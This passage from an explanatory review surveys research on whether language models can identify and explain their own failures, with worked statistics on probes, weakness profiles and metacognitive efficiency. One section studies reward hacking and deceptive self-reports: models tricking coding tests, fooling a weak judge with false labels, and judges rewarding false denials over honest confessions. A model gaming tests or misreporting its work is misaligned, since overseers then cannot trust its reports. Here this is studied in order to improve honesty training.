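Luo and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to intervene. The model wrote several possible questions. If the probe predicted a success rate of 0.6 or lower after any of them, the model asked the teacher one of the questions and rewrote the step. The most selective version intervened only if a separate model trained to grade reasoning also gave the step a low score. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged from the published groups. The version without a probe used only one of the three sets of problems.

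| When the model intervened | Solutions affected | Originally wrong | Change if originally correct | Change if originally wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and outside grader agree | 539 | 51.4% | −7.4 | +7.4 | +0.22 |
| Probe alone, at regular intervals | 1,233 | 29.7% | −5.1 | +7.6 | −1.31 |
| Nearly always, without a probe | 1,686 | 21.1% | −2.3 | +6.9 | −0.35 |

The most selective version was quite good at finding wrong solutions, but intervening on the solutions it flagged barely improved accuracy, because losses on correct solutions nearly offset the gains on wrong ones. Much of its success at detection seems to have come from the outside grader, since a far smaller share of the flagged solutions were wrong when the probe worked alone.

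Some gains and losses would appear even if the questions had no effect. When the model tries again, it can't improve on problems it got right in all five original samples or do worse on problems it got wrong in all five. The overall change is more reliable because it combines both groups, and it was close to zero in the most selective version.

One possible reason the questions didn't help is their wording. Several of the printed examples don't test the reasoning at all, including one that asks whether the argument would still hold if a hall contained 1,001 students instead of 1,000. The teacher's replies also rarely pointed out a mistake. With the models' reasoning mode off, about 25% of replies on competition problems confirmed the step and 6% corrected it. Luo and colleagues add that any question signals doubt, which can lead a model to abandon a correct solution. So the activations around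 a question could help predict failure even when the question did not identify the error.

Probes also miss many failures. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe applied at the end of the reasoning rated between 47% and 82% of wrong solutions as more likely right than wrong, depending on the kind of failure and the size of the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used activations to predict correctness before the model stated an answer, with an AUROC of 0.758. But on another set of questions, built to test the effect of difficulty, a baseline that combined token probabilities with features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. A signal remained when the study compared two answers to the same question.

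### When the judge can't check the diagnosis

A reward for honesty is only as good as the judge's ability to recognise it. OpenAI's judge has no record of whether the model really complied, so it has to assess the evidence in the confession. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty can still be the best strategy. If h is the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and d is the chance that it accepts a false denial, then honesty earns more whenever

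h > d

In the paper's example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking the tests earns more on the main task. But the model can easily prove that it cheated by showing how the trick works. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, the model does better to confess as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time.

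An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, as in the letter example, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with false labels, so the judge's verdicts on the answers became less accurate. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure to comply. Even a weak judge could apparently verify a confession that pointed to a particular sentence.

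The argument is weaker for failures that are hard to explain or detect. Suppose the judge accepts an honest account of a subtle problem 90% of the time, because it sometimes misunderstands the account, and accepts a denial 99% of the time, because it would almost never find the problem itself. Denial then receives more reward on average. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues similarly objected that a model may learn to say what a person would conclude from the signals that are easy to check, even without intending to deceive. If the model reports that nothing is wrong, verifying the report is as hard as checking the original work.

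Why a model failed is harder to verify than whether it broke a rule. Anyone can count the words in a sentence, but the transcript of a failed geometry problem may not show whether the model misread a condition or lacked a theorem. Suppose 30% of a model's failures come from misreading and 70% from missing theorems. The judge can't tell which is which, but it accepts misreading as the explanation 80% of the time and a missing theorem 60% of the time. If each accepted explanation earns a reward of 1, a model that always gives the true cause earns an average of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66. A model that always blames misreading earns an average of 0.80 but is right only 30% of the time. Training on this reward would make the explanations more convincing and less accurate.

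Researchers could get around this by training the model on failures they cause deliberately, for instance by deleting a necessary line from a problem or breaking a tool. The judge could then compare the cause the model names with the real one. The skill would still have to transfer to failures that nobody planted. The confession format has another limit. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer every question on the form honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

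## Can a model list its own kinds of weakness, and how is the list checked?

Checking a claim such as "I make errors when counting under constraints" takes a set of tests, because the claim covers many answers the model has not written yet, while a confession covers only one. Researchers have good methods for finding a model's weaknesses without relying on its self-reports, and they could use the same methods to score a model's own list of its weaknesses. There is little evidence so far that models can write an accurate list.

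### What makes a claim testable

To test the claim about counting, researchers first need a rule for what qualifies as a counting problem. "How many four-digit numbers are even and have no repeated digit?" clearly qualifies, but a scheduling puzzle might or might not. Researchers have to set the rule before seeing the model's answers, or they may be tempted to classify a problem as counting because the model failed it.

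The test problems also have to be new. If a model fails five counting problems and concludes that it is bad at counting, those five can't also confirm the conclusion. *Where RL Breaks* takes this precaution with phrases that predict failure. It finds the phrases in one part of training and measures success rates on later steps.

Suppose the model then fails 30 of 60 new problems. This shows a weakness only if the failure rate is higher than some baseline, such as the model's failure rate on other mathematics problems. If that baseline is 30%, chance alone would produce 30 or more failures in 60 about one time in a thousand. Five failures in ten problems is the same failure rate, but chance would produce at least that many 15% of the time.

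The comparison also identifies the weakness. If the model fails half of all counting problems, with or without constraints, its weakness is counting in general.

A model's claim about its own weakness can name a topic or a mechanism. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "failure mode" as a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause, which describes how a model fails as well as what the questions are about. For example, "I am bad at logarithms" names a topic, while "I forget to check whether a solution is allowed inside the logarithm" names a failure mode. A failure rate on logarithm problems can confirm only the claim about the topic. To test the claim about forgetting, researchers could write pairs of similar equations where the check changes only one of the answers. A model that forgets the check should fail mainly on that equation.

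### The Self-Execution Benchmark

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, tested how well 15 models predict their own behaviour. The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Associations:** The model lists five words it associates with a target word. In a separate session, it sees a set of words and predicts which of them it listed.
- **Restrictions:** The model predicts whether it will answer a request, which may concern crime or danger. It then receives the request in one session and judges in another whether its response answered it.
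- **Difficulty:** The model ranks four exam questions from easiest to hardest for itself. The true ranking puts questions it answers correctly ahead of those it gets wrong, and then puts shorter answers ahead of longer ones.

The models did poorly. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best average score, 73%, and only GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored above two thirds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest estimated ability on ordinary benchmarks, averaged 50%. Across the models, general ability correlated with average score at 0.59.

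Ezra and colleagues compare every score with 50%, the expected result of guessing. On the association task, however, always predicting "no" would have scored above 50%, because most of the words shown were not on the models' lists. The best model scored only 63% on that task. On restrictions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32%, well below 50%, though replies in the wrong format also counted as errors. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they would not answer a request and then answering it.

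The difficulty task is the closest to self-diagnosis. Larger models ordered about 70% of question pairs correctly, and smaller ones about 60%. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% on this task and their non-reasoning counterparts 68.7%, although the reasoning models answered more of the exam questions correctly (88.2% vs. 80.1%).

But this task mostly measures whether a model can predict the length of its answers. If a model gets 88% of questions right and its errors are independent, only about 21% of pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one. The order of the other pairs depends on length alone, so a model could do fairly well without knowing which questions it would fail.

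### Writing a question the model would fail

Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, give the correct answer, and explain why it expected to fail. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions, which they then answered correctly. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France, explaining that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the recommended value of the gravitational constant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which of several "berries" is not botanically a berry.

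Ezra and colleagues conclude that the models' beliefs about their limitations do not match their abilities. The question about France supports this, since even a small model should predict that it will answer correctly. The other examples are weaker evidence because the instructions make success difficult. A model that can supply the correct answer can usually give it again later. If the model has a false belief, it will probably put the wrong answer in the answer key and have no way to detect the error.

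The task is still possible, because some questions are easier to write than to answer. A model could multiply two large primes and ask for a digit of each prime, or shuffle a list and ask for the original order. Ezra and colleagues suggest questions like these and report that no model tried one. But thinking of them takes ingenuity more than self-knowledge, since factoring a large number is hard for any language model.

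A single question also reveals little about a general weakness. If a model correctly predicts that it fails half of all constrained counting problems and then writes one, it still has about an even chance of answering it correctly.

A fairer test would have the model name a category and someone else supply the questions. For constrained counting, a short program could generate random problems and find each answer by checking every possibility. The model would not need to know any of the answers, and researchers could measure its failure rate over hundreds of problems.

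### Building a weakness profile from outside

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a weakness profile as a set of plain-language descriptions of the capabilities on which a model performs poorly. Overall accuracy can hide large differences between capabilities. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of problems that apply trigonometry to geometry.

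EvalTree finds such differences by building a "capability tree":

1. A language model reads each problem and its solution and describes the skill required.
2. A second model converts each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of similar descriptions.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the problems into groups with similar vectors, then keeps dividing those groups into smaller ones.
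4. A language model names each group by summarising the groups inside it.

The method then tests whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, solving 14 of 40 problems is significantly below, because a model with a true accuracy of 50% would solve 14 or fewer only 4% of the time. Solving 7 of 20 is also 35% accuracy, but it is not significantly below, because a model with a true accuracy of 50% would solve 7 or fewer 13% of the time.

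EvalTree reports a group only if its larger subgroups are also significantly weak. If a model does badly in algebra only because of abstract algebra, reporting "algebra" would be misleading, so the method searches further down the tree. It does not correct for the number of tests, so if a model's true accuracy were exactly at the threshold in 100 groups, about five would look weak by chance. Zeng, Wang and colleagues leave it to users to account for this when choosing the threshold.

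### Measuring whether a profile is right

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses to compare a profile with. Zeng, Wang and colleagues therefore simulated a model with ten weaknesses of their own choosing, such as using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. The simulated model's chance of solving a problem was

chance of success = 0.7 × d^m

where m is the number of chosen weaknesses that the problem involves. With d set to 0.2, the chance is 0.7 for a problem that involves none, 0.14 for one weakness and 0.028 for two.

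They then compared each profile with the chosen weaknesses by looking at which problems each covers. Two descriptions can therefore match even if their wording differs:

precision = average, over the weaknesses in the profile, of the share of their problems that involve a chosen weakness

recall = average, over the chosen weaknesses, of the share of their problems that the profile covers

The table shows the results for profiles with ten entries. TextDiff shows a language model 50 failed and 50 solved problems, prompts it to list possible weaknesses, and keeps those where accuracy is lowest. QualEval sorts the problems into a single layer of categories and reports the weakest.

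| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

QualEval covered almost every relevant problem because its categories were so broad. One was "employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies", which could describe most of mathematics. A model could likewise score well on recall by listing "complex reasoning" as a weakness. EvalTree missed more problems, but its entries were far more specific, including one that named Vieta's formulas.

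These scores depend partly on GPT-4o mini, which matched problems to each description. But profiles can still help in choosing training problems. Zeng, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 128 new problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found. Its accuracy rose 2.5 times as much as it did with new problems covering mathematics in general.

### Searching for weaknesses that benchmarks miss

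A tree built from an existing benchmark can contain only the skills that the benchmark tests. Huang and colleagues search for others by having a language model write new problems, using web search and computer code to verify the answers. Some of the new problems explore unfamiliar topics, and others change the details of a problem the search has already tried. The search chooses which problem to build on by giving each candidate a score:

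score = failure rate on its variants + β × √(log(visits to the parent) / visits to the candidate)

The first term favours problems whose variants the model often fails, and the second favours problems the search has rarely visited. The number β sets the balance between them.

ProbeLLM then groups similar failures and asks a language model to describe each group. The request includes failures from the edge of the group, each paired with a similar problem that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs discourage overly broad descriptions. For example, if the tested model fails to count arrangements with two constraints but succeeds with one, "counting arrangements" is too broad a description of the weakness.

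In searches that started from MMLU questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 68%. The search keeps returning to areas where the model fails, so these percentages are not ordinary failure rates. To measure a failure rate, researchers would have to write new problems from the finished description and test the model on each one.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) looks for similar patterns in agents. In one group of failures, the task required a JSON data file, but the agent kept researching until the run ended and never created it. That description is more useful to a developer than a standard label such as "incomplete work". Some of these groups persisted when the researchers changed the model or the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

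*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped tasks by which of 18 models passed them. It predicted a model's failures from the other models' results with an AUROC of 0.88 on 2,664 tasks. A model could therefore describe many of its own weaknesses correctly just by knowing what language models tend to get wrong.

### Scoring a model's own list

Suppose researchers test a model on 40 categories of a subject and find that it is weak in 12. They show the model the 40 category names, without any results, and ask it to pick the ten in which it is weakest. Six of its ten choices are among the 12, so its precision is 6/10, or 0.6, and its recall is 6/12, or 0.5.

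Ten categories chosen at random would have a precision of 0.3 (12/40) on average. The chance that at least six of them would be right is about 2.6%, so the model's list probably contains information about its weaknesses.

The researchers then ask a different model which ten categories are hardest for language models in general. Over several attempts, the precision of its lists against the original model's weaknesses averages 0.55.

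| List | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ten categories at random | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| All 40 categories | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Another model, asked about language models in general | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| The model's own list | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The model's own list beats random choice by 0.30, but 0.25 of that comes from general knowledge about language models rather than knowledge of itself. The remaining 0.05 is half a category in a list of ten, which could easily be luck.

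The model may still know something specific about itself. If its weaknesses are typical, an accurate list will look much like a generic one. Categories in which the model is unusually weak or strong would be more informative, since a generic list would be wrong about them.

Precision and recall also depend on where researchers set the threshold for weakness. With a stricter threshold, only six of the 40 categories might count as weak. If the model had named four of those six, its precision would fall to 0.4 and its recall would rise to 0.67.

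### Training systems described as self-aware

Some training systems find a model's weaknesses and then generate practice problems to address them. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, call their system "self-aware". They first train a model with RLVR and record its accuracy on each problem during every pass through the training set. A problem counts as a weakness if

highest accuracy < 50%, and accuracy tends to fall over time

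A problem whose accuracy went from 40% to 30% to 20% would count as a weakness. Taken literally, the rule excludes a problem that the model fails every time, because accuracy that starts at 0% cannot fall. However, Liang and colleagues describe such problems as weaknesses too.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then identifies the concepts behind the failed problems and combines them into new problems, with more for subjects that had higher failure rates. Other models check the quality of the new problems and supply the answers.

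A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the new problems averaged 56.7% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for a version trained for the same number of steps on the original problems. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points. The smaller model's 10.0-point gain uses single-attempt scores on two AIME contests, and it falls to 8.3 points with the published averages over 32 attempts. Because the comparison model had none of the new problems, some of the gain may come from having more varied problems, whether or not they targeted weaknesses.

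*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, because both of its RL-trained agents practised on synthetic tasks. The agents handled simulated customer-service requests, such as returning an order. In SENTINEL, a language model regularly reads a sample of failed attempts, along with the actions the agent should have taken and the rewards it received. The model looks for recurring errors, such as choosing the wrong version of a product, and another component writes tasks that target those errors.

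SENTINEL raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 66.4% to 74.9%, while RL on general tasks raised it to 69.0%. The share of tasks the agent would complete three times out of three rose from 43.2% to 51.2% with SENTINEL and to 47.4% with RL on general tasks. When the agent had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, SENTINEL raised its success rate from 74.3% to 78.1%, whereas RL on general tasks lowered it to 68.1%.

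These results suggest that targeting weaknesses helps, but they are only indirect evidence that the diagnoses were correct, because a task based on a mistaken diagnosis could still provide useful practice. Wang and colleagues also note that their method responds only to failures that occur during training, so it may miss rare ones.

### Diagnosing errors without an answer key

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes DiagEvo, which works without known answers. One model, the "challenger", writes mathematics questions, and another, the "solver", attempts each one several times. The solver's most common answer is treated as correct. A separate model that receives no training, the "diagnostician", compares an attempt that reached a different answer with one that reached the common answer and records the first difference in their reasoning.

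In one example, the solver had to find x in

log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3

The algebra gives 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3, but only the larger value is allowed, because x has to be greater than 5. One attempt checked this and another did not. The diagnostician recorded the cause as a missing check after an algebraic step, and the challenger wrote new questions that required similar checks. Average agreement among the solver's answers to later questions of this kind rose from 48% to 75%. The system marked the weakness as "Mastered" because agreement had passed its 70% threshold.

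As with the self-agreement reward in KnowRL, high agreement does not guarantee correct answers, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge this. After five rounds of training, the solver's most common answer was right on 75% of 200 questions with human-verified answers. DiagEvo may therefore treat a correct attempt as a failure.

Even so, an 8-billion-parameter solver trained with DiagEvo averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero, an earlier method that does not diagnose errors. A version of DiagEvo that did not target the recorded causes reached 69.5%, so the targeting appears to account for 2.8 of the 4.5 points gained over R-Zero.

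### Reading test results is not self-knowledge

SwS, SENTINEL and DiagEvo find weaknesses by examining records of what a model did. None of them requires the model in training to know or state what it is bad at. SwS applies a fixed rule to accuracy figures, and DiagEvo never shows its solver the list of weaknesses. In DiagEvo, a much larger diagnostician raised the solvers' mathematics scores by only 1.0 to 1.2 points. The diagnostician also did not have to come from the same model series as the solver. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 diagnostician, OctoThinker-8B reached 52.7% in mathematics, compared with 46.0% for R-Zero.

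This is a practical way for a developer with the records to improve a model, but any capable reader could make the same diagnosis from them. By contrast, Yang and colleagues selected medical questions for training using each model's learned tendency to delegate, so the choice depended partly on the model's self-assessment.

To test self-knowledge, researchers would have to withhold the records from the model. They could ask it for its weaknesses in a new conversation, score its list against external tests, and compare the list with one that another model writes from the records. They could repeat this as training changes what the model gets wrong. In SENTINEL, the agent often failed early in training by skipping a required action, and later more often by breaking a shop policy, for example by not asking the customer for confirmation. An agent that knew its own weaknesses would update its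 list to reflect such a change without seeing the records.

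## How is self-knowledge told apart from a general sense of difficulty?

A model can predict many of its own failures from the general difficulty of problems, without any self-knowledge. Many language models fail at olympiad geometry, so a model that delegates all of it will often be right, but the same choice would be right for many other models.

The text of a question is a useful predictor of whether a model will answer it correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) predicted which factual questions Llama-3-8B would get right. A text-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters turned each question into a vector, and a classifier learned from Llama's past results which vectors went with correct answers. The classifier had no access to Llama's activations, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on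 six datasets. A self-assessment with an AUROC of 0.70 on such questions would therefore be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Much of the question-only classifier's success came from recognising topics. In the ParaRel dataset, Llama answered most questions correctly in some domains and few in others. When Seo and colleagues tested the classifier on domains absent from its training data, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The AUROC of a probe on Llama's own activations also fell, from 0.89 to 0.70, but the probe's lead over the classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as an approximate measure of self-awareness, since the classifier, a small model, may miss features of a question that Llama detects.

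The question-only classifier learned from Llama's results, so it could pick up weaknesses that other models don't share. Anyone with those results could learn the same weaknesses. It is therefore easier to show that a self-assessment is specific to one model than to show privileged access, which requires information that no outsider could use.

### Other explanations for a good score

A model can score well on self-assessment for at least four reasons that don't involve self-knowledge. Each needs its own control.

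| Explanation | How it raises the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | The model usually succeeds, so predicting success is usually right | Compare with a base-rate predictor, or with random choices that delegate equally often |
| Recognisable source | The model can tell a school problem from a contest problem by its style | Shuffle the decisions within each benchmark |
| Generic difficulty | The model fails the problems that most models fail | Hold other models' success constant, or score only problems on which equally skilled models differ |
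| Greater task skill | A more skilled model has clearer evidence about which answers are right | Adjust the confidence score for task skill |

These controls don't replace one another. Shuffling within a benchmark still leaves some of its problems harder than others, and adjusting for skill doesn't control for generic difficulty.

### Adjusting confidence for task skill

In psychological studies of confidence, people who are good at a task usually also give confidence ratings that separate their right answers from their wrong ones well, because the same evidence informs their answers and their ratings. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed a way to correct for this effect of task skill. Fleming and Lau (2014) used it to define metacognitive efficiency, which is how much of the available evidence a person's confidence uses.

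The method applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. It assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies around one average for positive sentences and another for negative ones. Task skill, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

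Here the hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the person calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences they call positive. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

An ideal observer is more confident when the evidence is further from the cut-off between the two answers. If it has no bias towards either answer, its scores are as follows.

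| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |

Both observers make full use of their evidence, so the whole difference in AUROC comes from task skill. To remove it, researchers calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings they actually recorded:

metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

Suppose a model answers 84% of questions correctly, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would have the same AUROC, so the model's efficiency is 1/2. A model with the same AUROC but 69% accuracy, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1, would have an efficiency of 1.

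*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been removed. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models used much of their evidence but never all of it.

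AUROC largely followed task skill, measured by d′ (rank correlation 0.9). For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks while efficiency did not. DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral judging speech and writing, but a lower efficiency. Comparing AUROC alone before and after RLVR therefore risks confusing self-knowledge with task skill, which training usually raises.

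The standard version of the ratio assumes that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for both kinds of sentence. It also assumes that confidence uses the same evidence as the answer, but a model that reasons further before stating its confidence might gain new evidence and score above 1. Servajean and Servajean add that recent work has challenged the view that the ratio is fully independent of task skill and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

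A model can also have high efficiency without self-knowledge. An ambiguous sentence gives any reader weak evidence, so a model whose confidence follows the evidence will be less confident on sentences that are hard for everyone. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) likewise note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that confidence can correlate with accuracy without the model representing anything about its own states.

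### Open-ended questions

Most tests of self-diagnosis use open-ended questions, for which d′ is undefined because the model doesn't choose between two answers. Researchers have sometimes calculated the ratio anyway. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites one such study, which tested four models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and found large differences between subjects.

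Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, used the ratio in an earlier version of the paper but now rejects it for such questions. Without a two-way choice, both d′ and meta-d′ have to come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. Cacioli's replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

efficiency = information that confidence gives about correctness / total uncertainty about correctness

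Under Rule C in the earlier example, the model solves 90% of the problems where it states a confidence of 0.9 and 30% of those where it states 0.3. Knowing the stated confidence reduces the uncertainty about each result from 0.97 to 0.68 bits on average, so this measure gives about 0.30. Rules A and B score zero because each assigns the same confidence to every problem.

With token probabilities as the confidence signal, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had efficiency scores between 0.15 and 0.30 on TriviaQA. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, without exception. This was largely because the automatic scorer often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and efficiency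 was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on another set of questions. Four models are too few to show whether the two are related.

This measure adjusts for how often a model is right, but not for the clearer evidence that a more skilled model has. It ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC, so the adjustment changed little here.

### Shuffling decisions within each benchmark

Yang and colleagues' mathematics test combined 300 school problems from GSM8K, 100 competition problems from MATH500 and 90 AIME problems. To measure how much of the score comes from telling these sources apart, they shuffled their RLVR-trained models' decisions within each source. If a model had delegated 60 of the 90 AIME problems, it still delegated 60 after the shuffle, but a random 60. They repeated the shuffle 100,000 times for each model and averaged the macro F1 scores.

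| Model | Macro F1, actual decisions | Macro F1, shuffled within source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.804 | 0.739 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.801 | 0.705 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.772 | 0.681 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.076 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.886 | 0.833 | 0.052 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.034 |

The actual decisions were better by 3.4 to 9.6 points, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But random choices for Qwen3-4B score about 0.47, so the model could get most of its improvement over chance by delegating at a different rate in each source.

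The remaining advantage could still come from a general sense of difficulty, since some AIME problems are harder than others. A test on Omni-MATH, a single benchmark with difficulty ratings, doesn't settle this. The trained Qwen3-4B chose SELF-SOLVE on 91% of the problems in the easiest band and 6% in the hardest, but a good general sense of difficulty would produce the same pattern.

### Comparing decisions with another model's results

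Yang and colleagues tested for generic difficulty with a comparison model, OLMoE-1B-7B, from a different developer and trained on different text. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 722 coding problems from OLMoE and from two Qwen3 models. They used partial correlation to check whether each Qwen3 model's decisions were more closely related to its own success rate than to OLMoE's.

A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related after accounting for a third. Suppose a comparison model solves 50 of 100 problems. Another model, X, solves 40 of those 50 and 10 of the rest. X chooses SELF-SOLVE on 40 problems picked at random from the 50 that the comparison model solved, and on 10 picked at random from the rest.

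On average, X can solve 34 of the 50 problems it keeps and 16 of the 50 it delegates. Its decisions therefore have a correlation of 0.36 with its own success, although it has no idea which problems it can solve within either group. Both its decisions and its success have a correlation of 0.6 with the comparison model's success. The partial correlation removes this shared part:

partial correlation = (0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6) / √[(1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.6²)] = 0

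Now suppose model Y solves and keeps as many problems as X in each group, but is better at choosing which ones to keep, so that it can solve 42 of the 50 it keeps and 8 of the 50 it delegates. The correlation rises to 0.68 and the partial correlation to (0.68 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.5. Y's decisions, unlike X's, contain information that the comparison model's results do not.

The table shows the results for the Qwen3 models, which were trained to assess themselves on mathematics or science but not on code. The last two columns compare their decisions with a rule that delegates the same number of problems but picks the ones OLMoE solved least often.

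| Model and training subject | Correlation with own success, controlling for OLMoE's | Correlation with OLMoE's success, controlling for own | Macro F1, model's decisions | Macro F1, OLMoE rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

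All four sets of decisions by the Qwen3 models followed the deciding model's own success more closely than OLMoE's. They also beat the OLMoE rule, even though that rule used 32 tested solutions per problem and the Qwen3 models saw only the problem text. Among problems that OLMoE solved about equally often, the decisions still did better than chance.

### Is one comparison model enough?

These results show that the Qwen3 models' decisions contain information that OLMoE's results lack. That information may not be about the Qwen3 models themselves, because one model's success rate can be a poor measure of general difficulty. For example, OLMoE may fail both moderately and extremely hard problems every time, in which case its success rate would be zero for both.

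A model with no self-knowledge could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose a problem's general easiness for language models has a correlation of 0.9 with Qwen's success and 0.6 with OLMoE's, and that nothing else links the two. Their success rates would then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with each other, close to the 0.53 that Yang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B. Suppose also that Qwen's decisions have a correlation of 0.4 with general easiness and are otherwise random. They would have a correlation of 0.36 with Qwen's success and 0.24 with OLMoE's, which gives these partial correlations:

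- with Qwen's success, controlling for OLMoE's: 0.28
- with OLMoE's success, controlling for Qwen's: 0.06

These are close to the real results for Qwen3-4B. The 0.9 and 0.6 are invented, and the true values may fit this explanation less well, but the test can't rule the explanation out. The same objection applies to the OLMoE rule and to the comparison among problems that OLMoE found equally hard.

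Yang and colleagues checked that random variation in OLMoE's results was not the cause. Its success rates were consistent between two halves of the samples, with a reliability of 0.96. More samples would measure OLMoE's own success more precisely, but would not make it a better guide to what is hard for other models.

A pool of models about as skilled as Qwen would be a harder test, because averaging their results would cancel out many of their individual quirks. Saban predicted a model's failures quite accurately from other models' results, which suggests that such a pool could explain much of Qwen's pattern of failures. A close sibling, such as a separately trained model of the same size and family, would also be a demanding comparison, but it may share some of Qwen's particular weaknesses, so controlling for its results could hide real self-knowledge. A positive result against a sibling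 would therefore be strong evidence of self-knowledge, while a negative one would be hard to interpret.

### Swapping decisions between models

Yang and colleagues also applied each of three Qwen3 models' decisions on the mathematics test to all three models. If training teaches a model about its own ability, its decisions should fit that model better than they fit the other two. The table shows the share of SELF-SOLVE choices minus the share of problems each model could solve, in percentage points.

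| Source of the decisions | SELF-SOLVE choices | Applied to 1.7B (solves 78.2%) | Applied to 4B (solves 81.8%) | Applied to 8B (solves 82.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78.5% | +0.3 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.1% | +11.0 | +7.3 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.2% | +11.0 | +7.4 | +7.2 |

The average gap was 4.9 points when models were paired with their own decisions and 7.2 when they were paired with another model's. But this advantage comes entirely from the smallest model. The 4B and 8B models would both have had a smaller gap with the 1.7B model's decisions than with their own. The comparison also uses only totals, and Yang and colleagues call it only suggestive. Scoring every set of decisions against every model's capability labels, problem by problem, would be more informative.

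### Problems on which equally skilled models differ

A more direct way to remove the effect of general difficulty is to score two equally skilled models only on problems that one solves and the other doesn't. Suppose model A alone solves ten problems and model B alone solves another ten. A rule based on general difficulty gives both models the same confidence on each of these 20 problems. Since every success for A is a failure for B, the rule's AUROC always averages 0.5 across the two models. If it is 0.6 for A, for example, it must be 0.4 for B. If the models' own predictions average more than 0.5, they must contain some information about how the two models differ.

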